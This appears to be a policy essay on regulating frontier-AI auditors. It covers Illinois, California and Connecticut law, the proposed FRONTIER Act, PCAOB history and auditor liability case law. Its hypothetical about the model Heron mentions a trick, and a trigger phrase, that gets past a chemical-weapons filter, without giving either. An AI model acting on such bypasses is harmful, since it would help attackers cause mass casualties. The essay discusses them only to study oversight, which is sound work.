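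Under the act, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe any material departure from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

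The penalties, however, apply only to large developers. A company that fails to get the required audit, makes a misleading statement about its safety or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Because these companies all had revenue above $500 million the previous year, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, and the act gives no one else a right to sue.

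The standard for auditors is also weak. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few practices for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted. If Lind spent two days on work that needed two months, the attorney general might struggle to name the standard she had broken.

Officials would also see little of her work. Tarn must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and send the redacted report to the state. If officials ask for the full report, Tarn may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act exempts an auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them, but it gives the state no specific power to demand them or to order a second audit. Tarn may also forbid Lind to take notes or copy documents, which would leave less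 for anyone to check later.

If a Tarn employee who manages safety risks reported a bad audit, the act would protect that person from retaliation. It would not protect Lind's staff, who are more likely to know what she left out.

### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The better known, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write, by the start of 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organisations (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and the designation mainly certifies expertise.

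The assessed company may pay its verifier "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues Tarn over harm that Heron caused, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is relevant to the case but not conclusive.

The enacted version of SB 813 has no liability shield and no commission, but some descriptions of it are out of date. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that certification may protect developers from liability, as an early version of the bill would have done. A California State Assembly committee paper describes a later version, with a new state commission and two levels of standards.

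The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of factors including misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding. The law sets no fines and does not require anyone to repeat an audit.

Its companion, AB 1405, matters more for an auditor like Lind because it regulates auditors whether or not they want a designation. Starting in 2029, the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow a published safety framework, so an audit of whether Tarn did so would probably be covered.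 A laboratory that only measured how well Heron answered chemistry questions might not need to register.

AB 1405 contains several of the rules on conflicts of interest that evaluators have so far mostly written for themselves:

- A firm may not audit a system or control that it designed or ran for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- For 12 months after leaving the client, a person may not audit matters for which they had significant responsibility there.
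- The report must disclose important gaps in the evidence or access, and the firm must keep its supporting documents for ten years.

An earlier version of the bill would have stopped Lind from taking a job at Tarn for a year after the audit. Under the enacted law, she could apply as soon as her part in the audit ended. The legislature also dropped a sentence that expressly banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The general duty to report findings objectively probably still covers this, but a lawyer could dispute that more easily than an express ban.

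Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the firm from the register and referring it to the attorney general. The firm first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. AB 1405 generally counts licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

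This gives California a party that bears the duty, a fairly detailed standard and a serious sanction, since an unregistered firm cannot legally do the work. Detection is the weak point, because the agency's power to investigate begins with a complaint and nothing requires it to inspect a sample of audits. New York also relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and it missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found.

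### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's scheme is one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a long law that also covers subjects such as companion chatbots and social media. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates the law's enactment to 27 May. The state's consumer protection department will run a pilot to test whether private verifiers can help ensure that companies obey state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the bill analysis in Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The department may approve up to five verifiers, and a university policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations.

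The office's summary of the pilot mentions no fine for a verifier and no re-inspection of its work. The department's main power over verifiers may be its control over who takes part. The institute could discover that a verifier's reports were poor, but its job is to judge whether the programme works, not to discipline firms. Under the same law's whistleblower rules, the attorney general can seek up to $1,000 from a frontier developer for each breach.

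### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create federal duties, but it is still pending in committee. The U.S. House text, dated 22 July 2026, has separate rules for a yearly compliance audit and for assessments by licensed verifiers.

The compliance audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It closely resembles the Illinois audit, including in the wording of several clauses. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published framework, and the lead auditor would sign the report.

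There are two main differences. A developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, or $365 million over a year, and both federal and state attorneys general could seek the money. A developer that redacted its published report would also have to send the responsible official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an unredacted copy. (The drafting is untidy here, because another clause gives officials access only to a redacted report.)

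As in Illinois, the fines apply to developers, not auditors. Compliance auditors also would not need a federal licence, so the government could not revoke one.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. If Tarn were that large and Lind's firm took the job, the process would go roughly as follows.

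1. *Licence.* The firm gives the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its methods, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
2. *Access.* Tarn must let the firm see unredacted records and speak to staff when it reasonably needs to. Any security restrictions must be narrow, and the report must describe any that materially limited the work.
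3. *Report.* At least every six months, the firm sends a report to Tarn and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Tarn cannot hold back a finished report. The lead partner certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the firm was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed federal rules.
4. *Response.* Tarn has 14 days to tell the firm what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The firm then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and Tarn must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary.
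5. *Updates.* If the firm decides that new information has made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must report this within seven days.
6. *Emergencies.* If it decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill bans a verifier from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding that it had broken this or any other duty in that part of the bill. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and methods that technology has made obsolete.

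A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. To keep it, the verifier would have to show that it had found the problem and recommended a good enough remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry the remedy out. This gives Lind a strong reason to record every weakness she finds. It might also tempt her to list 50 minor ones, so that her report would already mention whatever went wrong later.

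The Under Secretary could see the firm's supporting papers and order a new assessment to reproduce its findings. This is the clearest power to re-inspect an audit in any text discussed here. But the bill sets no minimum number of re-checks and does not require a different firm to do them, though the Under Secretary could presumably insist on one.

Here too, the fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. The attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce this part of the bill, possibly against a verifier, but that power appears under a heading about developers' violations. A separate clause protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. The main sanction for verifiers is therefore losing their license.

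Tarn's duties also have a gap. It could be fined for refusing access or failing to answer a report, but the bill's list of punishable breaches does not include rejecting a recommendation. Unless federal regulations required more, Tarn could reply on time that it planned to do nothing. It would risk an emergency order only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

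### The duties side by side

Neither the Illinois and California laws nor the federal bill gives the hospital a right to sue Lind merely because it relied on a false report. Officials enforce these duties, so in practice she would owe them to the state. The table compares the other parts, using the official summary of the pilot for Connecticut.

| Text | Standard for the auditor | How a breach could come to light | Sanction on the auditor | Fine on the developer | Does anyone re-inspect audits? |
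|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Generally accepted auditing standards | Redacted reports; the developer's whistleblowers | None | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Not required |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Independence rules; industry standards where they exist | Complaints; the auditor's whistleblowers | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | None | Possibly, after a complaint |
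| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Criteria that the agency has yet to write | Yearly reports on methods and funding | Loss of designation | None | Not required |
| Connecticut pilot | Not specified | Evaluation of the pilot | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Generally accepted approaches and best practices | Unredacted report sent to officials | None | Up to $1m a day | Not required |
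| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | The licensed plan and federal rules | Certified reports; access to working papers | Loss of licence | Up to $1m a day | When the Under Secretary orders it |

One reason to fine only the developer is that it can pass the cost on to the auditor. Tarn's contract could make Lind's firm pay for any penalty that a bad audit caused. That works when the auditor was careless and Tarn suffered for it, but it works badly when Lind hid something as a favour to Tarn, because Tarn would hardly want to sue her and might not want a court to see what she knew.

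### An auditor who hides a serious weakness

Suppose Lind finds a simple trick that gets past the filter meant to stop Heron from helping with chemical weapons. Tarn's managers already knew about the trick and released Heron anyway. Lind leaves it out of her report and signs. A year later, a former colleague gives her notes to the authorities.

*Illinois.* Much depends on what Tarn's framework promised. If it ruled out releasing a model with a known way past its safeguards, Tarn broke the framework and Lind failed to report a material departure from it. The attorney general could fine Tarn up to $1 million for breaking the framework. The attorney general might also argue that a knowingly false audit was not the independent audit the act requires, but the penalty for that would also fall on Tarn. Lind would face no penalty under the act, though other laws, such as those on fraud, would still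 apply. If the framework promised nothing about known weaknesses, Lind's omission might not even count as a breach.

*California.* From 2029, the colleague could report Lind's firm through the agency's website, and the firm could not lawfully retaliate if the colleague still worked there. The agency could remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to respond. If the firm also had a designation under SB 813, it could lose that too. But AB 1405 lets the agency decide whether to investigate, and neither law provides for a fine.

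*Connecticut.* The pilot's summary gives no clear answer. The department might stop working with the firm, and the institute might mention the episode in its evaluation.

*The federal yearly audit.* Under the bill, Tarn could be fined for each day it broke its framework. As in Illinois, it has no penalty for Lind.

As a federal verifier, Lind would have broken the ban on knowing omissions and signed a false certificate. If she had also concluded that the trick created an imminent catastrophic risk, she would have missed the 72-hour deadline. Once the Under Secretary made a finding against her firm, revoking its licence would be mandatory.

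Losing a licence is a heavier penalty for some firms than for others. Suppose Lind's firm has *n* equally profitable clients and *p* is the chance that her silence leads to revocation. An honest report may cost the firm one client. Silence puts all *n* at risk, so if money were all that mattered, honesty would pay when

p × n > 1.

With five clients, the chance would have to exceed 20%. A firm with only one client would lose that client either way, so the threat of revocation could not make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

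If the Under Secretary had one report in ten re-checked at random, and re-checks found this kind of omission half the time, *p* would be 5% for each report. Over eight reports in four years, the chance of at least one detection would be about 34%, enough to deter a firm with five clients if the trick still worked. But Tarn could quietly repair the filter after the first report, and later re-checks might then find nothing.

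A fine on the verifier would help. If each client is worth $4 million to Lind's firm, as Tarn was in the earlier examples, losing all five clients costs $20 million. Adding a $20 million fine would lower the chance of punishment needed to make honesty pay, from 20% to 10%. Officials might also be more willing to fine a firm than to revoke its licence, since revocation could close one of the few firms able to assess Heron.

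## What a profession could add: licensing, discipline and reporting on the client

If the government revoked her firm's licence, Lind could join another audit firm the next week. An accountant who signs a false audit can lose the right to sign audits anywhere. If AI auditing became a profession, a licensing body could discipline Lind herself, and the profession's rules might also define what she owes the public when a client wants her to keep quiet.

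### The working parts of a profession

A profession has at least four features. People must qualify to enter it, usually through examinations and supervised work. A code requires members to put the public before the client, and a disciplinary body can expel those who break it. The law also reserves some work for members, so expelled members lose their living.

| Part | Auditors of American listed companies | AI auditors in December 2026 |
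|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry | Examinations, supervised work and a state licence | Voluntary certificates only |
| Code that puts the public first | Binding, with detailed rules on independence | Voluntary standards for evaluators |
| Power to expel | A national board can bar a person or a firm | Associations can drop members, who may carry on working |
| Reserved work | Only registered firms may do these audits | None until 2029, when California will require registration for some audits |

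Tarn can hire an auditor who follows neither ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, nor the code of ethics that a British consortium is preparing. If the AI Evaluator Forum expelled Lind for leniency, Tarn could still hire her and might even prefer her.

### Andersen, Enron and the reforms of 2002

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. It had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, had audited Enron since 1985 and approved those accounts.

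Andersen's auditors had passed examinations, held licences and belonged to a profession with a code, and some of them saw the danger at Enron. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it, noting that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an internal expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Soon after the partners' discussion, Andersen removed him from Enron's work, following a complaint from Enron. When regulators began to investigate that autumn, Andersen's staff destroyed documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then it was too late to save the firm.

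Andersen stood to lose far more by hiding problems at Enron than it earned in fees from the company. But the partners who handled Enron's account gained from keeping the client happy, while the whole firm bore the loss. Peer review, in which the large firms checked one another's quality controls, did not help either. Deloitte gave Andersen's controls a favourable report around the time Enron collapsed.

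Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, and listed companies must pay a fee to fund it. Only two of its five members may be or have been certified accountants, and an accountant may chair it only after at least five years out of practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the members and must approve the board's rules and budget.

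Every firm that audits a listed company must register with the board. Inspectors make annual visits to firms with more than 100 such clients and visit the others at least once every three years. They choose which audits to examine, including any that are the subject of a lawsuit. In an investigation, the board can demand working papers and testimony. It can also bar a person or revoke a firm's registration for refusing to cooperate, so an auditor like Lind could not escape by changing employers.

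The act also deals with the ties between auditors and clients:

- *Banned services.* An audit firm may not keep its client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other things.
- *Partner rotation.* The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over after five years, although the firm may stay.
- *Cooling-off.* A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or similar officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

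The cooling-off rule would let Lind become Tarn's finance chief, but her old firm would lose the audit, so her colleagues have a reason to watch how she treats Tarn. The rule covers only a few senior posts, though, and an AI auditor is more likely to leave for a research job with valuable shares. A version for AI would therefore need to cover technical posts and the heads of safety and security. Partner rotation would suit AI better than replacing the whole firm, because the specialists who know Tarn's systems could stay while someone new took over the final judgement.

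### Whether inspection improved audits

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' opinions on the controls that companies use to keep their accounts accurate. An adverse opinion means that the auditor found a serious weakness. The predicted chance that an audit firm would later give a client an adverse opinion was 5.2% if inspectors had often criticised the firm's control audits (the 90th percentile) and 2.0% if they had rarely done so (the 10th).

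After critical inspections, auditors became more likely to issue adverse opinions on companies that had misstated their accounts. This suggests that they were finding real problems, not just becoming more negative about every client to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, at least among the firms that the board inspects every year. The increase fits with auditors doing more work, and it means that clients paid for the improvement.

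Investors seem to have trusted companies' figures more after the board began inspecting their auditors. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured how far share prices moved when companies announced unexpectedly high or low profits. If investors trust a company's figures more, the same surprise should move the price further. After the board began inspecting large American audit firms, the price reaction for their clients grew by almost 20% relative to that for American-listed foreign companies whose auditors it had not yet inspected. The effect also appeared among clients of smaller audit firms, which the board first inspected at different dates over three years.

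That result concerns investors' trust, which could rise even if audits stayed the same. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study. The result makes a reasonable case that inspection helped when combined with the evidence on adverse opinions and the finding by Lamoreaux (2016) that foreign auditors open to inspection reported more serious weaknesses. None of this work shows that the gains exceeded the costs.

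Inspections work less well when auditors can predict them. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams at large firms could often guess which audits their own firm would inspect, and concentrated their effort on those. If Lind knew a second team would check only her audit of Tarn, she might give her other clients less attention.

### Attempts to abolish or weaken the board

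In 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters in the Senate said this would save about $771 million over ten years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. The saving was doubtful because fees, not general taxes, fund the board. The Senate removed the provision after its parliamentarian ruled against it.

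The SEC then weakened the board. It removed four of the five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The act had let the SEC remove members only for serious misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the fee that supports it fell by 18.4%, according to Ho (2026) in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*.

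In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By August it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

That month, the board published remarkably good results for the four largest firms. The board calls an audit seriously deficient when the firm signs its opinion without enough evidence.

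| Year of inspection | Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, four largest firms | EY alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts the last row. He calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14–17%, and that chance could hardly explain the difference. A year earlier, the board had published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement, but it published none this time. Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and neither the board nor the SEC has said whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

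Kramer accepts that interference is speculation. The published deficiency rate would fall whether auditors had improved or inspectors had become lenient, and the act keeps the underlying papers confidential. The rate also affects the board's budget. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* suggests that if rising deficiency rates once justified a larger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. On that reasoning, a board that stopped inspecting rigorously would find fewer problems and appear to need less money.

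Logothetis told investors in April that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to find risky audits, and that they might then examine more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could target inspections better, but the assessments will make a firm look better than it is if its teams work harder on audits they expect the firm to check.

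Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. To protect it from capture by any one government, they would let several governments appoint and remove its directors and would fund it from several sources. The PCAOB's recent history supports that precaution. A compulsory fee freed the board from relying on Congress for money, but the SEC still controlled its membership and budget.

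### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

An auditor's promise of secrecy helps her get access. If Tarn expected Lind to publish whatever she saw, it would show her as little as possible. But the same promise could stop her from warning people in danger.

Suppose Lind finds 80% of Tarn's grave problems because Tarn trusts her to keep quiet, and Tarn fixes 70% of those, or 56% of the total. Now suppose a law requires her to tell the government about any that Tarn leaves unfixed, and Tarn fixes 95% of those she finds. More grave problems get fixed under this duty unless Tarn hides so much that Lind finds fewer than 59% of them. A right of access would limit how much Tarn could hide, so a duty to warn works best when the auditor also has that right.

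Financial auditors in the United States have had a duty of this kind since 1995, under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It works in stages:

1. An auditor who sees signs of an illegal act must work out whether it probably happened. Unless it is clearly trivial, she must tell managers and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and senior managers fail to deal with it, she must report to the full board when their failure would justify resigning or changing her opinion.
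3. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, she has one more business day to send the SEC her own report. Resigning does not excuse her from this.

The law protects her from private lawsuits over what that report says.

Engineers have a broader duty to report, with less formal procedure behind it. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, requires members to hold public safety "paramount". If a client overrules them and endangers life or property, they must notify the client and any appropriate authority. In a case the society's ethics board considered in 1989, an engineer had agreed to keep his report on an occupied apartment building confidential. The owner told him about electrical and mechanical faults that could injure the tenants. The engineer warned the owner and mentioned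 the conversation in his report, but told no authority. The board concluded that he had acted unethically.

Auditors must act by clear deadlines when a law has been broken, whereas engineers must act when there is danger and have to decide how serious it is and whom to tell. The engineering society's code binds only its members, though state licensing boards have similar rules for licensed engineers.

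### A grave danger under a non-disclosure agreement

Suppose Lind discovers that Heron gives complete instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who adds a certain string of words to a request. Tarn's managers agree, but they refuse to restrict Heron before its next version comes out in three months, because customers would leave. Lind has signed an agreement not to tell anyone outside Tarn what she learns there.

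She can write to Tarn's directors. That would probably resolve many such cases, since directors would find it hard to explain after an attack why they had ignored a written warning. If the directors side with the managers, she can resign, but the agreement would stop her from saying why, so the hospital would learn only that Tarn had changed auditors.

She could also tell the government in confidence. American law protects people from trade-secret claims when they do this solely to report a suspected violation of law. If Tarn has broken its own safety framework in a state that makes the framework binding, she may have that protection. If the framework doesn't cover known weaknesses, Tarn may have broken no law. She would then be relying on a court to refuse to enforce the agreement because of the danger to the public, which is a large risk for a small audit firm.

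Going public would warn the hospital, but it would also tell attackers that the words exist. By contrast, an engineer who announces that a beam is cracked does not help anyone break it. Lind should therefore first warn someone who can restrict Heron without publishing the details.

The rule for financial auditors would not help if Tarn had broken no law. The engineers' rule would require Lind to act, but would not specify which official to call or protect her from legal action by Tarn. The best duty for AI auditors would probably combine the engineers' trigger with the auditors' deadlines and legal protection. Tarn's board might get two days to restrict Heron, after which Lind would have to give a named official enough detail to reproduce the problem. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral rule is similar, but applies only to licensed verifiers. The duty would need a narrow definition of grave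 danger, because an official who received 500 minor warnings might miss the warning about the nerve agent.

### Objections to making AI auditing a profession

Members of a profession can use its rules to protect themselves from competition. The engineers' society once banned members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 and held that the ban broke competition law. Large accountancy firms could similarly help to write an entrance examination for AI auditors that rewards knowledge of accounting procedures. Giving outsiders most of the seats on the disciplinary body would reduce this risk. Sarbanes-Oxley did this for the PCAOB, although an industry veteran has recently become its chair.

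Licensing can also leave too few people to do the work. By the rough estimate given earlier, auditing six developers twice a year would take 86 specialists, out of perhaps 100 available outside government. An examination that kept out 20 of them would leave 80, too few for those audits. Regulation can discourage firms too. The PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed Amendments Related to QC 1000* defends lighter rules partly by arguing that they would increase the supply of small audit firms. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* finds that clients of smaller firms inspected yearly may get better audits but pay significantly more.

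The law could meet much of this objection by requiring a license only to sign the audit. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do technical analysis in a limited role, and would train academics to join audits. A chemist could then test Heron without passing an exam in audit law, as long as a licensed auditor took responsibility for the conclusion.

A profession could also commit to particular methods too early, as a technical standard could. But its disciplinary body wouldn't need to decide which chemistry test is best to expel Lind for hiding a result, destroying her notes or taking a secret payment. Judging whether she was incompetent is harder, because that requires some agreement about what a competent auditor would have done.

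### What auditors could adopt without a statute

| Duty | Possible now, by contract or membership | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no other services to the client | A promise in the audit contract | A ban that covers every auditor |
| Rotation and cooling-off | The firm agrees to change its lead auditor, and to resign if she takes a job with the client | Penalties for firms that break the rule |
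| Outside inspection | The client lets a second firm see the working papers | Power to demand papers and testimony |
| Warning an authority | An exception in the non-disclosure agreement | A duty to warn, protection from lawsuits, and an official with power to act |
| Expulsion | Loss of membership | Loss of the right to do the work |

The exception in the non-disclosure agreement may be the most valuable change that needs no new law. One sentence could allow Lind to tell a named government office about a grave danger that Tarn has not fixed. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can also promise now not to retaliate against people who report weaknesses. In California, where courts rarely enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs, a cooling-off promise should come from Lind's firm and not from Lind.

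If Lind alone insisted on these terms, Tarn could hire someone less demanding. An association would help if all its members refused to work without them, though Tarn could still hire a firm outside it. The six companies that signed the White House accord could remove the incentive to do so by writing the same terms into all their audit contracts. They could also require independent review of the auditor's own work, which Desai recommends.

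Contracts also leave enforcement to Tarn, which might be glad if Lind failed to give a warning. The hospital never signed the contract.

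## Who can sue when an audit was wrong

The hospital cannot enforce a contract it never signed, but it may have other grounds to sue. Suppose Tarn's managers tell Lind that they have run all 40 of the chemistry tests they promised, when they have skipped four. She believes them and passes Heron without opening the logs. A year later, a man gets past Heron's safeguards with a trick that one of the skipped tests would have exposed, makes a toxic gas and injures 30 people on a train. Tarn withdraws Heron, and its share price collapses.

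Lind was careless, not dishonest. A bank had lent Tarn $50 million after Lind sent it her report, and a fund had bought $80 million of Tarn's shares after reading the published summary. The hospital group bought Heron because of the report and must now spend $4 million replacing Heron. Lind knew Tarn would show the report to hospitals. The injured passengers had never heard of Lind. No court appears to have decided a case like this about an AI auditor, so the best guide is how courts have treated accountants, ship surveyors and product certifiers.

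### Tarn's claim under its contract

A contract for professional work normally requires the professional to take reasonable care, even if it doesn't say so. Tarn could therefore claim for losses that both sides would have expected a careless audit to cause. The contract probably caps the amount, though. If the cap were twice the $3 million fee, Tarn could recover at most $6 million.

Tarn's managers also lied to Lind, and courts usually treat a company as knowing what its managers know. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court confirmed that a company whose managers committed fraud generally cannot make its auditor pay for missing it. Tarn would have a better claim if junior staff had skipped the tests and hidden this from the managers, because the managers would then have been paying Lind to find such failures.

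### Lenders, shareholders and customers

People outside the contract can sue for negligence. They must show that Lind owed them a duty of care, that she broke it, and that this caused their loss. When the loss is purely financial, courts limit the duty, because thousands of people may act on one report.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because allowing it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York later allowed such claims if the accountant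 knew that a particular person would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and had dealt with that person in some way.

Many other states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by judges and scholars. It extends the duty to a limited group of people whom the auditor intends the audit to guide, or knows the client intends it to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. The auditor need not have dealt with them or know their names.

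English law reached a similar position in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that a duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and circumstances in which it is fair, just and reasonable to impose one. The auditors owed Caparo no duty because the law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company, not so that anyone could decide whether to buy shares.

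| Claimant | New York | Section 552 | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, to which Lind sent the report | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| The hospital, which Lind knew Tarn would approach | No, without some contact | Probably | Perhaps |
| The fund, which read the public summary | No | No | No |

Under a broader rule in Section 552, people with a public duty to supply information must take care towards everyone that duty exists to protect. But a law written to prevent mass casualties probably doesn't exist to protect Tarn's shareholders. A legislature could settle much of this argument by stating in one sentence whom the audit is meant to protect.

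A dishonest auditor can owe damages to a much wider group than a careless one. Cardozo let the fraud claim against Touche go to a jury because certifying something as true to one's own knowledge, without having that knowledge, may be fraud. Lind could face the same claim if her report says that she examined the test logs when she did not.

### People whom the model injures

Courts protect people from physical harm more readily than from financial loss, but English judges have disagreed about how far this applies to inspectors.

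*Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995) concerned the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship that developed cracks in its hull in 1986. The ship was inspected by a surveyor for a classification society, a ship inspection body like Lloyd's Register. He called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million. International rules limited what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. The majority reasoned that a duty would upset how those rules divided losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who already had insurance. They also feared that societies would become reluctant to survey the riskiest ships.

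Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A passenger was hurt when a light aircraft crashed. Its owner had built it from a kit, allegedly with a propeller that did not suit the gearbox, and an inspector had certified it as fit to fly. The court held that the inspector and the association he worked for owed a duty to the passenger, who had suffered bodily injury and had no practical way to check the aircraft.

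The people on the train are more like the passenger than the cargo owners, because they had no contract that divided the risk. But an aircraft could not legally fly without its certificate, whereas Tarn could release Heron without Lind's approval. The people on the train would have a stronger case if the law required her approval.

American courts have allowed several claims against product certifiers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. A California court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. Two years earlier, a federal court had let a man sue Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

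Unlike Hanberry, the train passengers had not relied on the seal, but Section 324A of the Restatement may still help them. It covers someone who agrees to do work for a client and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect other people. If the work is careless, those people can claim for physical harm in some cases, including when the client relied on the work. So the passengers could argue that Tarn released Heron because Lind had passed it. That would be hard to prove if Tarn's managers knew about the skipped tests and never relied on her.

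A criminal chose to attack the train, and a crime like that often breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. American courts make an exception when the crime is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against, and the chemistry tests were meant to stop such a man.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland's client made

The largest test of a certifier's liability began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. EU law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. To save money, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that PIP had sold nearly a million implants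 by then, and puts the number of victims at 400,000. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued others, including TÜV.

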